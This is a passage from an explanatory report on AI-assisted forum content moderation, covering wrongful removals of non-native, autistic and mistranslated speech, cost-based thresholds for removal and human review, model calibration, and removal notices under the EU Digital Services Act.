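The two results may be compatible, because the rewritten papers were all grammatical and fit for publication, while the Japanese emails were learners' own work. If so, the writer of C has more reason to worry than a fluent second-language writer, who has little. However, neither study tested whether a model would judge that a text broke a rule, and a model can rate someone's Japanese poorly without removing their email.

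### Autistic writers

The evidence on neurodivergent writers is thin. *NeuroBridge* (2025) reviews research finding that many autistic people prefer direct, literal language, which others often mistake for bluntness. A reply like "This is a mistake. Reverse it." could easily come from someone who saw no need to soften it.

*Beyond Keywords* (2025) tested whether language models could identify prejudice against autistic people. The models frequently labelled "autie" and "aspie" as prejudiced even when autistic people were describing themselves. One test sentence compared talking to non-autistic people to playing chess with a colour the writer couldn't see. Only one of four models identified this as a harmless figure of speech, and another flagged it for comparing autism to invisibility. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) also found low agreement between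 models and human annotators on this kind of prejudice, but that finding concerns speech about autistic people rather than by them.

None of these studies measures how often moderators remove autistic people's posts, so the number of wrongful removals can't yet be estimated. We can reasonably expect some, because directness can be mistaken for hostility and unusual comparisons for nonsense.

### Errors made in translation

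Sometimes a moderator correctly reads the text it receives, but a translation error has changed what the person wrote. During Brazil's 2026 presidential election, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained to the electoral court about Meta's automatic translations. Wallace reports that the campaign cited comments such as "Flávio futuro presidiário!!", which calls Lula's opponent Flávio Bolsonaro a future prisoner. Meta's software had translated this as "Flávio future president!!"

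The campaign saw this as part of a wider bias against Lula. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. The court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally, but by early November it had not decided whether to fine the company.

The complaint about translation concerned what people read on the screen, not a removal. A moderation model working from the same translation would read an attack as a compliment, and better judgment of English could not correct that. The reverse mistake can be dangerous. In a panel discussion summarised in dig.watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025), Marwa Fatafta of the digital-rights group Access Now described a Palestinian construction worker whom the authorities wrongly detained after Facebook mistranslated his Arabic post as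 a threat.

Reading a reply in its original language avoids translation errors, but it helps only if the model knows that language well enough. Sabadin and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, a safety model reported to cover 119 languages, on hateful statements that contained no slurs or swearing. The larger of the two versions they tested missed 9% of the statements in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters. Its makers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, so the test was outside its intended use. Even so, a company shouldn't rely on a list of supported languages.

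The software company should give its model both the original reply and the translation. If the case for removal depends on a translated word, someone who knows the language should check that word first.

### Prose that looks machine-written

The writer of C might try to avoid this by using a translator, which could turn the reply into "The discontinuation of the free plan will leave smaller customers without an accessible point of entry." That is clear, but it also sounds like a chatbot, and many forums now remove replies for that, so the writer could lose the reply in either form.

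Communities have good reasons to refuse generated text. It takes almost no effort to produce, but other members have to spend time reading and checking it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT's answers in December 2022 because too many were wrong but looked plausible. A person who posts a generated answer may also be unable to answer follow-up questions about it. Members of a support group for bereaved parents came to hear from other parents, so a generated message of sympathy would disappoint them even if it were sensible.

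These reasons apply much less to someone who had something to say and used software to put it into English. Style is poor evidence of whether a language model translated a complaint or invented it, since the same model can do both. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of them as machine-written. Today's detectors may be better, but a false accusation is hard for an honest writer to disprove.

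The company's forum has no rule against generated text, so the moderation model should ignore the question. A community that wants such a rule could write it like this:

> Post only what you yourself want to say and can answer questions about. You may use software to translate or correct it. We do not remove replies for their style alone.

This lets moderators act on better evidence, such as an account that posts forty long answers in ten minutes, or an invented source that the poster can't explain. It will let some generated replies through, but an accurate, on-topic one does little harm to a software forum. The bereaved parents have more to lose and may want a stricter rule, but they should still exempt translation.

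### Restating a reply before judging it

To avoid judging a speaker it has invented, a moderation model can work out what a reply means before it considers the rules:

1. Read the reply together with the opening post, the message it answers and the relevant part of the thread, including any tables or pictures.
2. Restate the reply in plain words, keeping its target, its claim and its strength.
3. List any other readings that the words and the thread support.
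4. Choose the most reasonable reading, which is the one that fits the words and the thread with the fewest added assumptions.
5. If no reading is clearly the most reasonable and the choice would affect the decision, ask the author.

Haiku's results with parent comments show that the first step is necessary but not enough. The model should therefore use the thread to work out what words like "it" and "the small ones" refer to, but it shouldn't guess at the writer's mood, politics or background.

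When a model restates a reply in standard English, it may change the writer's meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models favored standard English when continuing a text, even one written in African American English. "They be changing the prices" means that the company changes its prices regularly, but the restatement "They are changing the prices" loses that accusation. The model should therefore keep the original beside the restatement, and before removing a reply it should point to the words in the original that break the rule.

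The most reasonable reading isn't always the kindest, as the sarcastic remark about Priya's mathematical genius shows. The model should also check that it would choose the same reading if the reply were about somebody else or took the other side.

Asking is useful for a reply such as "Someone needs to sort Priya out." In British English this could mean that someone should help her, discipline her or hurt her. If the thread doesn't make the meaning clear, the model could ask, "What would you like to happen?" Answering takes the writer a minute, which is usually better than losing a legitimate reply.

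It is unclear how much the whole procedure would improve accuracy. In the study of otome players, a step-by-step prompt did worse than one with good examples. So before adopting the restatement, the company should compare decisions made with and without it on its own replies.

Reply C is a good case for the procedure. Read alone, "Free plan go, then the small ones sit outside the door" might be about children whom somebody has locked out of a house. The announcement makes that reading unreasonable and leaves these:

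| Reading | Fit with the words and the thread | Breaks a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| New small customers will have no way to get started | Good: "then" presents this as a result of ending the free plan | No |
| Small customers who use the free plan now will lose access | Good, for the same reason | No |
| Small customers will sit outside the company's office in protest | Weak: nobody has mentioned a protest | No, because a peaceful protest is not a threat of harm |

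The first two readings of C fit about equally well, but the model doesn't have to choose between them. Under either one, C criticises an effect of the announcement and breaks no rule, so the model leaves it up without asking its author to clarify. An employee who wants to answer the complaint may still need to ask which customers the author had in mind.

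## Choosing between leaving, asking, holding and removing

The model could leave C up because no reasonable reading of it broke a rule. Other replies will be harder to judge, and the model can do more than leave a reply up or remove it. This table lists its options from mildest to most severe.

| Action | Cost to the poster | Cost to the readers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it | None | They see any violation it contains |
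| Collapse or label it | Fewer people read it, and some of them start out suspicious | A click, or an extra line of text |
| Ask for a revision | A few minutes' work, which some people won't bother with | They may never get the new version |
| Hold it for a person | A delay, during which the discussion may move on | They miss the reply until someone approves it |
| Remove it | The reply, and perhaps the wish to post again | They lose whatever was useful in it |

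The milder actions suit doubtful cases and minor violations, and shouldn't be used as a compromise for replies the company dislikes. Reply A breaks no rule, so collapsing it would hide a complaint from most readers without a reason the company could cite.

Asking for a revision works best when a reply combines a fair point with a violation. A reply like "Whoever wrote this pricing plan is garbage, and the cost table contradicts itself" should be removed, but the model can send the text back to its writer and offer to post it without the insult.

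Labels have little effect on readers who distrust whoever wrote them. In *Robust Content Moderation*, Kominers and Shapiro (2024) analysed a mathematical model in which a moderator can block, flag or alter a message before a reader acts on it. They proved that the moderator can be sure of changing what readers do only by removing information. But removal also prevents good uses of that information. Instructions for a bomb, for example, could also help someone make fertiliser. The moderator should remove a reply that contains a customer's bank details, because a label would not protect the customer. Removing B would stop readers from checking the cost table, which is a reason to keep B. The result is less useful for insults, which hurt Priya without giving anyone information.

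### When to remove a reply

Let *p* be the probability that a reply breaks a rule, *F* the cost of a wrongful removal and *M* the cost of a missed violation. Removing the reply is a mistake only if it was legitimate, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − *p*)*F*. Leaving it up is a mistake only if it broke a rule, so the expected cost of that is *pM*. Removal is cheaper when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

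*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the same formula. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, then *F* = 4, *M* = 1 and the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8.

The formula doesn't help anyone choose the costs. *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs* (Bhatia and Sukthankar, 2024) points out that the community can still vote against a bad comment that gets through, while a good one that the moderator rejects is unlikely to get a second look. This is one argument for a high *F*. Priya might set the ratio differently, and so might a company's accountants. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the moderation vendor Zefr, estimated the cost of a mistake from the customers a business would lose over it. By that method,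 silencing the writer of A counts as a cost only if the business loses customers as a result.

### Adding a human reviewer

Now suppose a person can review the reply, which adds a loss of *R* = 0.3, and assume for now that reviewers never make mistakes. Review has a lower expected loss than leaving the reply up when *pM* > 0.3, which means *p* is above 0.30. It has a lower expected loss than removal when (1 − *p*)*F* > 0.3, which means *p* is below 1 − 0.3/4 = 0.925. The model should therefore leave up replies with *p* below 0.30, send those from 0.30 to 0.925 to a person and remove those above 0.925.

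*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves that a three-way rule of this kind has the lowest expected loss if the probabilities are accurate and the reviewers make no errors. The middle range shrinks as the loss assigned to review, *R*, increases, and with these values of *F* and *M* it disappears when *R* reaches 0.8.

The invented classifier for insults scored A at 0.10, B at 0.78, C at 0.35 and D at 0.93. Under the three-way rule, the model leaves A up, removes D and sends B and C to a person, who should keep both.

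The model also has to decide whether readers can see a reply while it waits for review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) treats this as a separate decision from whether to send the reply for review. If the harm from wrongly showing or hiding a reply builds up steadily over time, the earlier formula applies, because the only options until the reviewer arrives are to show the reply or hide it. The model should hide a reply during the wait only if it scores between 0.8 and 0.925. B and C score below 0.8, so they should stay visible.

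Real reviewers do make mistakes. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) adds the expected cost of those mistakes to the cost of review. If the reviewer is wrong one time in ten, review costs

0.3 + 0.1 × [*pM* + (1 − *p*)*F*],

and the range worth reviewing narrows to between about 0.54 and 0.89. C would then stay up without review.

We can also use the costs to check quickly whether a filter is worth having. In the invented forum of 10,000 replies, the filter caught 270 of 300 violations and flagged 485 legitimate replies. The table gives the total cost of three ways to use that filter.

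| Policy | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everything it flags | 485 × 4 + 30 × 1 | 1,970 |
| Leave everything up | 300 × 1 | 300 |
| Have a perfect reviewer check all 755 flags | 755 × 0.3 + 30 × 1 | about 257 |

Under these assumptions, automatic removal is far worse than no moderation, and filtering with a perfect reviewer is only slightly better than none. A reviewer who is wrong one time in ten raises the total to about 478. A forum in this position should find a better filter or set a higher threshold before it hires more reviewers. But the calculation treats all 300 violations as equally minor, and some are much worse than others.

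### Threats and adverts

The next table keeps *F* at 4 and *R* at 0.3, assumes a perfect reviewer and changes only the cost of missing a violation.

| Suspected violation | *M* | Without a reviewer, remove above | With a reviewer, review between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.60 and 0.925 |
| Insult | 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 and 0.925 |
| Threat of harm | 40 | 0.09 | 0.0075 and 0.925 |

A person should look at any reply with at least a 1% chance of being a threat. The upper limit stays the same because it depends only on the burden of review and the harm of wrongful removal. While a possible threat waits for review, the model should hide it if the probability is above 9%, so it will hide some harmless remarks like "This plan is killing me". That is tolerable if somebody checks them within minutes, but hard to justify if they stay hidden all weekend.

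The model needs a separate probability for each kind of violation. A single score of 0.5 for "harmful" could mean a possible shoe advert or a possible threat to Priya, which call for very different actions.

### When the probabilities are wrong

All these thresholds assume that the model's scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the replies it scores at 0.8 break a rule. Many models are overconfident. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested 13 models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public test sets. All six general-purpose open models in the main comparison were overconfident. They also made very different mistakes, with one flagging 85% of the harmless items and another missing 54% of the harmful ones.

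There is a simple correction called temperature scaling. It divides the log-odds of a violation by a constant *T*:

corrected log-odds = log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] / *T*.

Hu chose *T* for each model using half of the items and tested it on the other half. The best values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction cut calibration error to between about a third and a sixth of its original size. A score of 0.95 becomes 0.75 with *T* = 2.7 and 0.58 with *T* = 9.0. The company's forum would have removed a reply automatically at the original score, but would send it to a person at either corrected score.

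A company can't copy the value of *T* from a test like this, because half the test items were harmful and only 3% of the replies on the invented forum break a rule. If the two sets were otherwise similar, a corrected score of 0.75 in the test would mean only about an 8% chance of a violation on the forum. The company should label some of its own replies and check how many break a rule at each score level. Since violations are rare, it will need extra examples of high-scoring replies.

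Asking a model how confident it is may or may not help. Bachar and colleagues cite studies that found models' stated confidence poorly calibrated and sensitive to prompt wording. In Hu's test, the models' stated confidence on a scale of 1 to 10 was better calibrated than the probabilities behind their answers, but worse for identifying their mistakes. Mazzoni and Failla examined the decisions that Jev and Laya made with a confidence of at least 0.8. Jev's confidence was useful in several settings for choosing which cases to automate, but Laya's was less useful, so a threshold that works for one system may fail on another.

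### Disputes between moderators on Reddit

*The Gray Area*, by Alipour and colleagues, examines 4.3 million moderation decisions made on Reddit over five years, 56% by people and 44% by bots. About one case in seven was *disputed*, meaning that moderators took opposite actions.

Within the disputed cases, 95% of the bots' first actions were removals, while 69% of people's first actions were approvals.

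People directly reversed the bot's removal in 93% of the disputes that began with a bot and ended with a person. This is weaker evidence against the bots than it seems, because a case counts as disputed only if somebody took the opposite action, so a reversal is almost guaranteed when a bot removes a comment and a person has the last word. It is also unclear how many disputes bots caused, because the paper reports that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a person but that only 46% involved a bot, and it doesn't reconcile the figures.

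One bot mistakenly removed a comment containing "entrenched" because its filter for a banned topic looked for the letters "tren". Another removed "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot" because it contained the word "idiot". People rarely reversed removals like the second one in the political communities, so a removal can be wrong even if no one disputes it.

Moderators disagreed most about cases that depended on intent. Among cases with a recorded reason, trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Moderators seldom disagreed about spam or formatting. When one person overruled another, the second had on average been a moderator for 51 days longer.

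The researchers also tested six language models on a sample of 24,000 cases, 1,000 from each community. Half the cases were disputed, and half of both the disputed and undisputed cases had ended in removal. The models received the comment and the community's name, description and rules, but not the rest of the thread. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on a balanced set.

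| Type of case | Scores of the six models |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, people only | 0.58–0.61 |
| Disputed, at least one bot | 0.56–0.60 |
| Disputed, people only | 0.39–0.52 |
| Undisputed, at least one bot | 0.38–0.51 |

The models did almost as well on disputes involving bots as on people's undisputed decisions, which suggests that a language model could correct some of the mistakes of keyword filters. They did no better than chance when people disagreed with one another. Even their best scores were poor, perhaps partly because the threads were missing. The researchers argue that disputed cases are inherently difficult and that better models may not be enough. That conclusion seems premature, because the newest model with a stated date is from August 2025 and none of the models could read the conversation.

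The study has other limits. The communities had all chosen to publish their logs, so they may not be typical of Reddit. The researchers identified bots by their usernames and treated the last action as the correct answer. Some disputes were routine, such as when moderators temporarily removed a whole thread and then restored it. The bots of that period were mainly rule-based, so the study is good evidence against letting a keyword list make final decisions but weak evidence about the language models that forums use now.

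### Few wrongful flags on Polis

Bhatia and Sukthankar's results look more encouraging for language models. They tested Mixtral, an open model, on Polis, a website where people submit short statements about a public issue and vote on one another's. One of the five discussions was about life in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the other four were about New Zealand issues such as housing and taxes. They prompted the model in eight ways and compared its decisions with those of the human moderators.

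On average, the model wrongly flagged 2% to 8% of the statements people had accepted, depending on the prompt. But its average F1 was only 0.08 to 0.24, because it missed most of the statements people had removed. With the simplest prompt, its results for Bowling Green imply that it caught roughly one in six of the removed statements.

Mixtral's low rate of wrongful flags doesn't show that it was good at telling legitimate replies from abuse. The researchers had tried to make it lenient. The moderators' job was also unusual, since Polis asks them to remove statements that repeat an earlier point or contain several ideas. A model that reads one statement at a time can't detect the repeats.

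It also doesn't contradict the findings from Reddit, which concern older bots and only the cases where moderators disagreed. At a rate of 6%, the average for the simplest prompt, the model would still wrongly flag 582 of the 9,700 legitimate replies on the invented forum. The study's more useful idea may be letting the model answer "unsure", which it did for 2% to 7% of statements, few enough for a person to read.

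### Whether human review can keep up

One objection to sending doubtful cases to people is that there are too many cases to review. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. If only 1% of those posts needed review, each reviewer would have 40,000 a month.

The objection is much weaker for a small forum. Checking all 755 flags from the invented filter would take less than 13 hours at a minute each, though a minute may be too little. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 Reddit moderators about their queue of reported and filtered posts awaiting review. Most of them regularly left the queue to look at the surrounding conversation, the poster's history or earlier decisions. A forum can save its reviewers some of this work by showing them the opening post, the message being answered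 and the words the model flagged as breaking a rule.

A large platform can reduce doubtful removals by raising the threshold for removal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that 10–20% of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta then switched off some of its least accurate systems, required more confidence before removal and sometimes added layers of review. Its mistakes in the United States fell by half within months.

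Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of what people viewed on Facebook, and violent content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributes both increases partly to what people were sharing, but says its efforts to reduce mistakes also contributed to the rise in violent content. SMEX, a digital-rights group, objects that Meta now measures violations under looser rules, which makes the change look safer than it was. That is a fair criticism of the harm figures, but it doesn't justify the mistakes Meta stopped making.

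Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct in the first half of 2026. At Facebook's rate, about 90,000 of every million removals are mistakes. Automation can also multiply errors suddenly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) acknowledges that a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025.

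Automating approvals first is safer. Meta already uses language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models are highly confident that the posts break no rule. If a model is wrong about one of these posts, a violation stays up, but nobody loses a legitimate reply. The company could do the same with A and keep its reviewers for B.

### Which replies to review first

When reviewers can't check everything, they should start with the replies where review saves the most. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves this for a fixed number of reviews. With a perfect reviewer, the expected saving is the cost of the better automatic decision minus the cost of review:

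saving = min[*pM*, (1 − *p*)*F*] − *R*.

These four invented replies show how the order works out, using the same costs as before.

| Reply | *p* | Expected saving | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible threat | 0.05 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Possible insult | 0.80 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Possible insult | 0.50 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Possible insult | 0.95 | −0.1 | Remove without review |

The possible threat comes first for review, even though it is probably harmless. After that, review is most valuable at 0.80, where leaving and removing are equally risky because wrongly removing a reply does more harm than wrongly leaving one up. Reviewing the insult at 0.50 is less valuable, even though the model's prediction is least certain there.

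Meta (2024) ranks posts for human review by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. This makes sense for limiting harm, but none of the three criteria reflects how wrongly hiding a post affects its author. A forum that follows the same order should also move a reply up the queue if the model has already hidden it.

The thresholds may need to change during the day. Lykouris and Weng show that fixed thresholds work badly when the number of posts or reviewers varies, because each new case delays the others. In their method, the system sends a post for review only if the expected benefit outweighs the extra delay. The software company could use a simpler version, raising the lower threshold for insults from 0.30 to 0.50 on the day of an unpopular announcement and lowering it again when the queue clears. That would leave up more possible insults without removing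 any more complaints.

Some cases need more than the next available reviewer. Bachar and colleagues had models answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". They propose sending cases with too little evidence to senior reviewers and using cases the rules don't settle to improve the rules. "Someone needs to sort Priya out" belongs in the first group, because a better rule wouldn't reveal what the writer meant. A customer's comment calling the mascot a creep might belong in the second. *Venire* (2024) presents a system for Reddit that predicts which cases moderators will disagree about and sends them to several people. On the company's forum, "Priya is incompetent" would be a good candidate for this kind of review.

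Held replies also need a time limit, or the queue could be used to suppress complaints, as Fashion Nova's allegedly was. If nobody has reviewed a hidden reply within a day, the model should apply the threshold for cases without a reviewer. The model would then remove a possible insult scored at 0.85, and the writer would at least have a decision to appeal.

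## Telling people what was removed and why

Posters can only appeal against a removal if they know about it, so they need a *removal notice*, a message that identifies the reply, the rule it supposedly broke and the way to appeal. Readers need some sign that a reply was removed. Outside researchers, journalists and regulators need records covering many decisions.

If the model removes D and tells its writer why, the writer can object, or post again and describe what went wrong with their bill without insulting anyone. A reader who sees "Reply removed: attack on a person" learns where the forum draws the line. An outside researcher can learn little from one removal, but could use ten thousand records to see which rules the forum enforces most and how often software decides alone.

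### Silent hiding

*Silent hiding*, often called shadowbanning, makes a reply invisible to everyone except its author, without telling the author. If the company silently hid B, the writer would still see it under the announcement and might wait all week for someone to explain the cost table. They would have no reason to appeal, so the mistake would probably be permanent. If the company silently hid C, the writer might think people had ignored them because of their English.

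Readers would see a thread with no gaps and could easily think few customers objected to the new prices, much as Fashion Nova's shoppers allegedly overestimated its ratings. A researcher who copied the page couldn't tell whether the company had hidden replies or nobody had written them. NIH's word filters usually hid comments silently too.

Shadowbanning also affects members whose replies are still visible. In *Content Moderation with Shadowbanning*, Hojati and Nault use a mathematical model to compare it with open removal. Users in the model can't observe whether a platform hides posts, so they form a belief about how likely it is. On the company's forum, anyone whose complaint got no answer could reasonably suspect that nobody else had seen it.

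The usual defence of hiding posts silently is that a spammer who isn't notified may keep posting adverts nobody sees instead of opening a new account. This is a fair argument for silently hiding posts from automated accounts, but it is much weaker for other members. A competent spammer can also check whether a post is visible by opening the page without logging in, which an ordinary customer is less likely to think of doing.

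### What European law requires in a notice

In the European Union, silent hiding is also usually unlawful. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services of every size to give a poster a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove, hide or demote a post because it is illegal or breaks their terms. The Act's preamble mentions shadowbanning by name. The table shows what the statement must contain and what the company could write to the author of D.

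| Required content | Example for D |
|---|---|
| What the service did and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries | We permanently removed your reply for all readers. |
| The facts behind the decision and, where relevant, whether it followed a report | The reply calls Priya in billing an idiot. Nobody reported it. |
| Any use of automation to find the post or make the decision | Our moderation software found the reply and removed it. |
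| The law or the term that the post broke, and why | It breaks our rule against attacks on people because it insults an employee. |
| The ways to challenge the decision | You can ask a person to check it. This page lists your other options. |

The fourth row is a useful test of the decision itself. If the company hid A because the complaint was embarrassing, it could not honestly name a rule that A broke.

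The reasons must be as precise as the service can reasonably make them, so that the poster can challenge the decision effectively. Many notices are much less precise than that. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), an interview study, one participant complained that TikTok's notices cite only "a Community Guidelines violation". A poster who gets that message can't tell which guideline they allegedly broke or which part of the post broke it.

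The service has to send the statement no later than the day the restriction starts. If the model hides a reply until a person reviews it, readers already can't see it, so the safest course is to tell its author immediately that the decision is provisional. Article 17 exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which covers most automated spam. The exemption probably doesn't cover E if a real customer posted the shoe advert once.

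Statements of reasons also help outsiders, because online platforms other than micro and small firms must send them, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Researchers can use it to count removals by the rule applied and by whether automation was used, but not to check whether a particular removal was right, because the database doesn't include the post.

### Markers and public logs

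A forum can tell readers about a removal by leaving a marker where the reply used to be. It can also publish a log that lists every removal with its date, the rule cited and whether a person or software made the decision. Lobsters, a link-sharing site for programmers, publishes such a log, and so do some Reddit communities. Alipour and colleagues used the Reddit logs to count disputes between moderators.

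Public removal notices can humiliate people who made an honest mistake. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion on Discourse's support site, one forum operator preferred to avoid them because members who feel shamed in front of the community may never forget it. Notices can also make a thread tiresome to read. A Reddit user complained that one legal-advice community's threads were hard to follow on a phone because every deletion came with an explanation.

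The company can avoid most of this with a short marker that leaves out the author's name. The log should never repeat an insult or a customer's bank details. But readers can't judge a removal without seeing the reply, and an off-topic comment about the app icon harms nobody. The log could therefore link to the full text of replies removed as off-topic. That would also make it harder for the company to remove complaints by calling them off-topic.

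Seeing an explanation for the removal of someone else's post may encourage people to participate more. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) draws on 85.5 million posts from two large Reddit communities, r/AskReddit and r/science. The researchers matched users who had seen a removal explanation in June 2022 with similar users who hadn't, and found that those who had seen one then posted and interacted more. However, people who see explanations may simply be those who spend more time on the site, and matching can correct only for differences that the researchers measured.

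### Whether explanations change what posters do

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) is the best-known study of removal notices. It sorted moderators' explanations for removals in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and used regression models to relate them to what the posters did next. Posters who received an explanation had lower odds of another removal. Explanations from people had no significant advantage over those from bots.

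However, moderators had chosen which removals to explain. In a thread about the study on the discussion site MetaFilter, also called *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), one commenter suggested that moderators might explain themselves mainly when they expect it to go well. A polite newcomer would then be more likely than an obvious troll to receive an explanation, and also less likely to break another rule. A regression can adjust for a poster's record but not for everything a moderator notices.

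Comparing people's behavior before and after a removal has a different flaw. Someone who insults a stranger may be at their angriest that day and calm down by the next morning even if the insult stays up. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) found a way around this in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*. They studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Its moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018, and usually replied with the reason and instructions for appealing.

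About 40% of the removals took more than two hours, and some authors went on commenting in the meantime. The researchers paired each of these authors with another whose rule-breaking comment stayed up for slightly longer. At the moment when the first author's comment came down, the second author had also broken a rule some hours earlier but had not yet lost the comment. The effect of removal is then

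effect = (*c*₁ − *c*₋₁) − (*c*′₁ − *c*′₋₁),

where *c*₋₁ and *c*₁ are the rates at which the first group's comments just before and just after that moment broke a rule, and *c*′₋₁ and *c*′₁ are the same rates for the second group. Any calming down that comes with time should affect both groups and cancel out.

Removing a comment made the commenter's next one less likely to break a rule. The researchers found this in 775 matched cases where commenters posted in other discussions and 1,139 where they stayed in the same one. Swearing also fell after removals in a simple before-and-after comparison, but the researchers found no evidence in the paired design that removal caused this, or that it made people more persuasive or more engaged.

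This is the strongest evidence here that removal itself changes behaviour, but it applies only to people active enough to comment again within hours, and only to their next comment. People whose comments were removed were also somewhat more likely to leave the community, and Srinivasan and colleagues could study only those who stayed. Since the moderators usually gave a reason, we can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the removal.

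In *Balancing Acts*, Shan and Qiu (2026) studied the same question using data on about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 Reddit communities. They compared how users changed after having a post removed with how other users changed over the same period. Those who had a post removed broke fewer rules afterwards and received more upvotes. Both effects were stronger among people who had received an explanation, according to *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026), the University of Florida's account of the study. They were also stronger after repeated removals and when users had seen other people's posts removed.

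This kind of comparison removes lasting differences between the groups and any trend they share. It doesn't automatically account for the angry day, because only one group had one. The results still agree with those from ChangeMyView, so removals with reasons probably teach some people the rules. It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from the reasons.

### Notices from bots and from people

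The results of the largest study so far don't favour human moderators. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million removal notices sent to about 9.3 million Reddit users between 2021 and 2025. It sorted the senders by account name into bots, shared "modteam" accounts and personal accounts presumably run by people.

For each poster they estimated the probability of three responses. Withdrawal, which they call self-censorship, meant posting much less than before. Resistance meant an unusually high rate of further removals, and compliance meant doing neither:

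P(compliance) = [1 − P(withdrawal)] × [1 − P(resistance)].

Notices from bots had the best results. Average withdrawal was 0.072 higher after notices from personal accounts than after notices from bots, and 0.085 higher after notices from shared accounts. These differences are noticeable but not dramatic, since the study's formula gives a withdrawal score of about 0.07 to someone who posts as often as before and about 0.16 to someone who posts half as often. Compliance was 0.045 higher for bots than for personal accounts and 0.078 higher than for shared accounts. Resistance was close to zero for most people, regardless of who sent the notice.

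Zhou and colleagues suggest that people see a bot as impersonal and bound by rules, and so don't take its notice as a judgment on them. That is plausible, but the bots also sent different kinds of notices. About 55% of their notices concerned account problems, such as an account that was too new to post, compared with 15% of the notices from personal accounts. A newcomer who has to wait a week has little reason to feel insulted. The mix of categories can't explain all of the bots' advantage, because it appeared within every category of violation and was larger for harmful content than for formatting. But even within a category, the bots may have handled the clearer cases.

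Longer notices were associated with more resistance, and the relationship was over four times as strong for low-quality or harmful content as for account problems. References to large numbers, such as the size of the community, were also associated with more resistance when the content was harmful. But notices that gave causes and reasons were associated with less resistance. The company should therefore give only the reason, without adding a paragraph about what its 40,000 members expect. It shouldn't rely too heavily on any one of these findings, because only 33 of the 480 tested combinations of wording and context remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

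Every case in the data came with a notice, so the study can't show whether a notice is better than silence. Most bots of that period also followed fixed rules, and people might react differently to a language model that decides whether they have insulted someone.

### Why people comply with moderators they distrust

Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School told a conference in 2025 that studies since 2022 had broadly found that people trust automated moderation less than human moderation (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). Katsaros and colleagues then had participants play users whose post had been removed, and these participants also rated language models below human moderators. But the models built trust when they explained decisions and helped users understand the rules.

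The distrust may depend on the case. Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022), in *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, ran a two-day experiment on a simulated social network, where nearly 400 participants saw a moderator act on a harassing comment. Participants questioned an AI moderator more than the alternatives only when the comment was ambiguous. If the same held on the company's forum, users would object little to software removing a shoe advert and much more to software judging B or C.

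These findings don't contradict the Reddit study, because trusting a moderator is different from complying with it. A user can think a bot is stupid and still reword a reply, because they want other people to read it and arguing with software seems pointless. Someone who respects a human moderator may feel more embarrassed by a correction and stop posting. The studies also covered different decisions, since the Reddit bots mostly checked things like account age, while the experiments asked people about judgments of harassment.

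The company shouldn't hide its use of automation to seem more trustworthy, which Article 17 would forbid anyway, and it shouldn't read a low rate of repeat removals as a sign that members approve of the model. It makes sense for the model to write the explanations and for people to decide the ambiguous cases. Wisniak lists clearer explanations among the most promising uses of language models in moderation. In 2023, Katsaros, Jisu Kim and Tom Tyler saw no necessary conflict between algorithms and people's sense that a procedure is fair.

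### When the removal was a mistake

Nearly all this research treats the removal as correct. Srinivasan and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote, setting aside the possibility that moderators had removed comments that broke no rule. By the usual measures, a bad outcome for the writer of B would count as a success. If they never criticised the company again but went on asking about exports, they would count as compliant under Zhou and colleagues' formula. If they switched to praising the new prices and collected upvotes, they would look like one of Shan and Qiu's improved posters, because upvotes measure whether a post is welcome.

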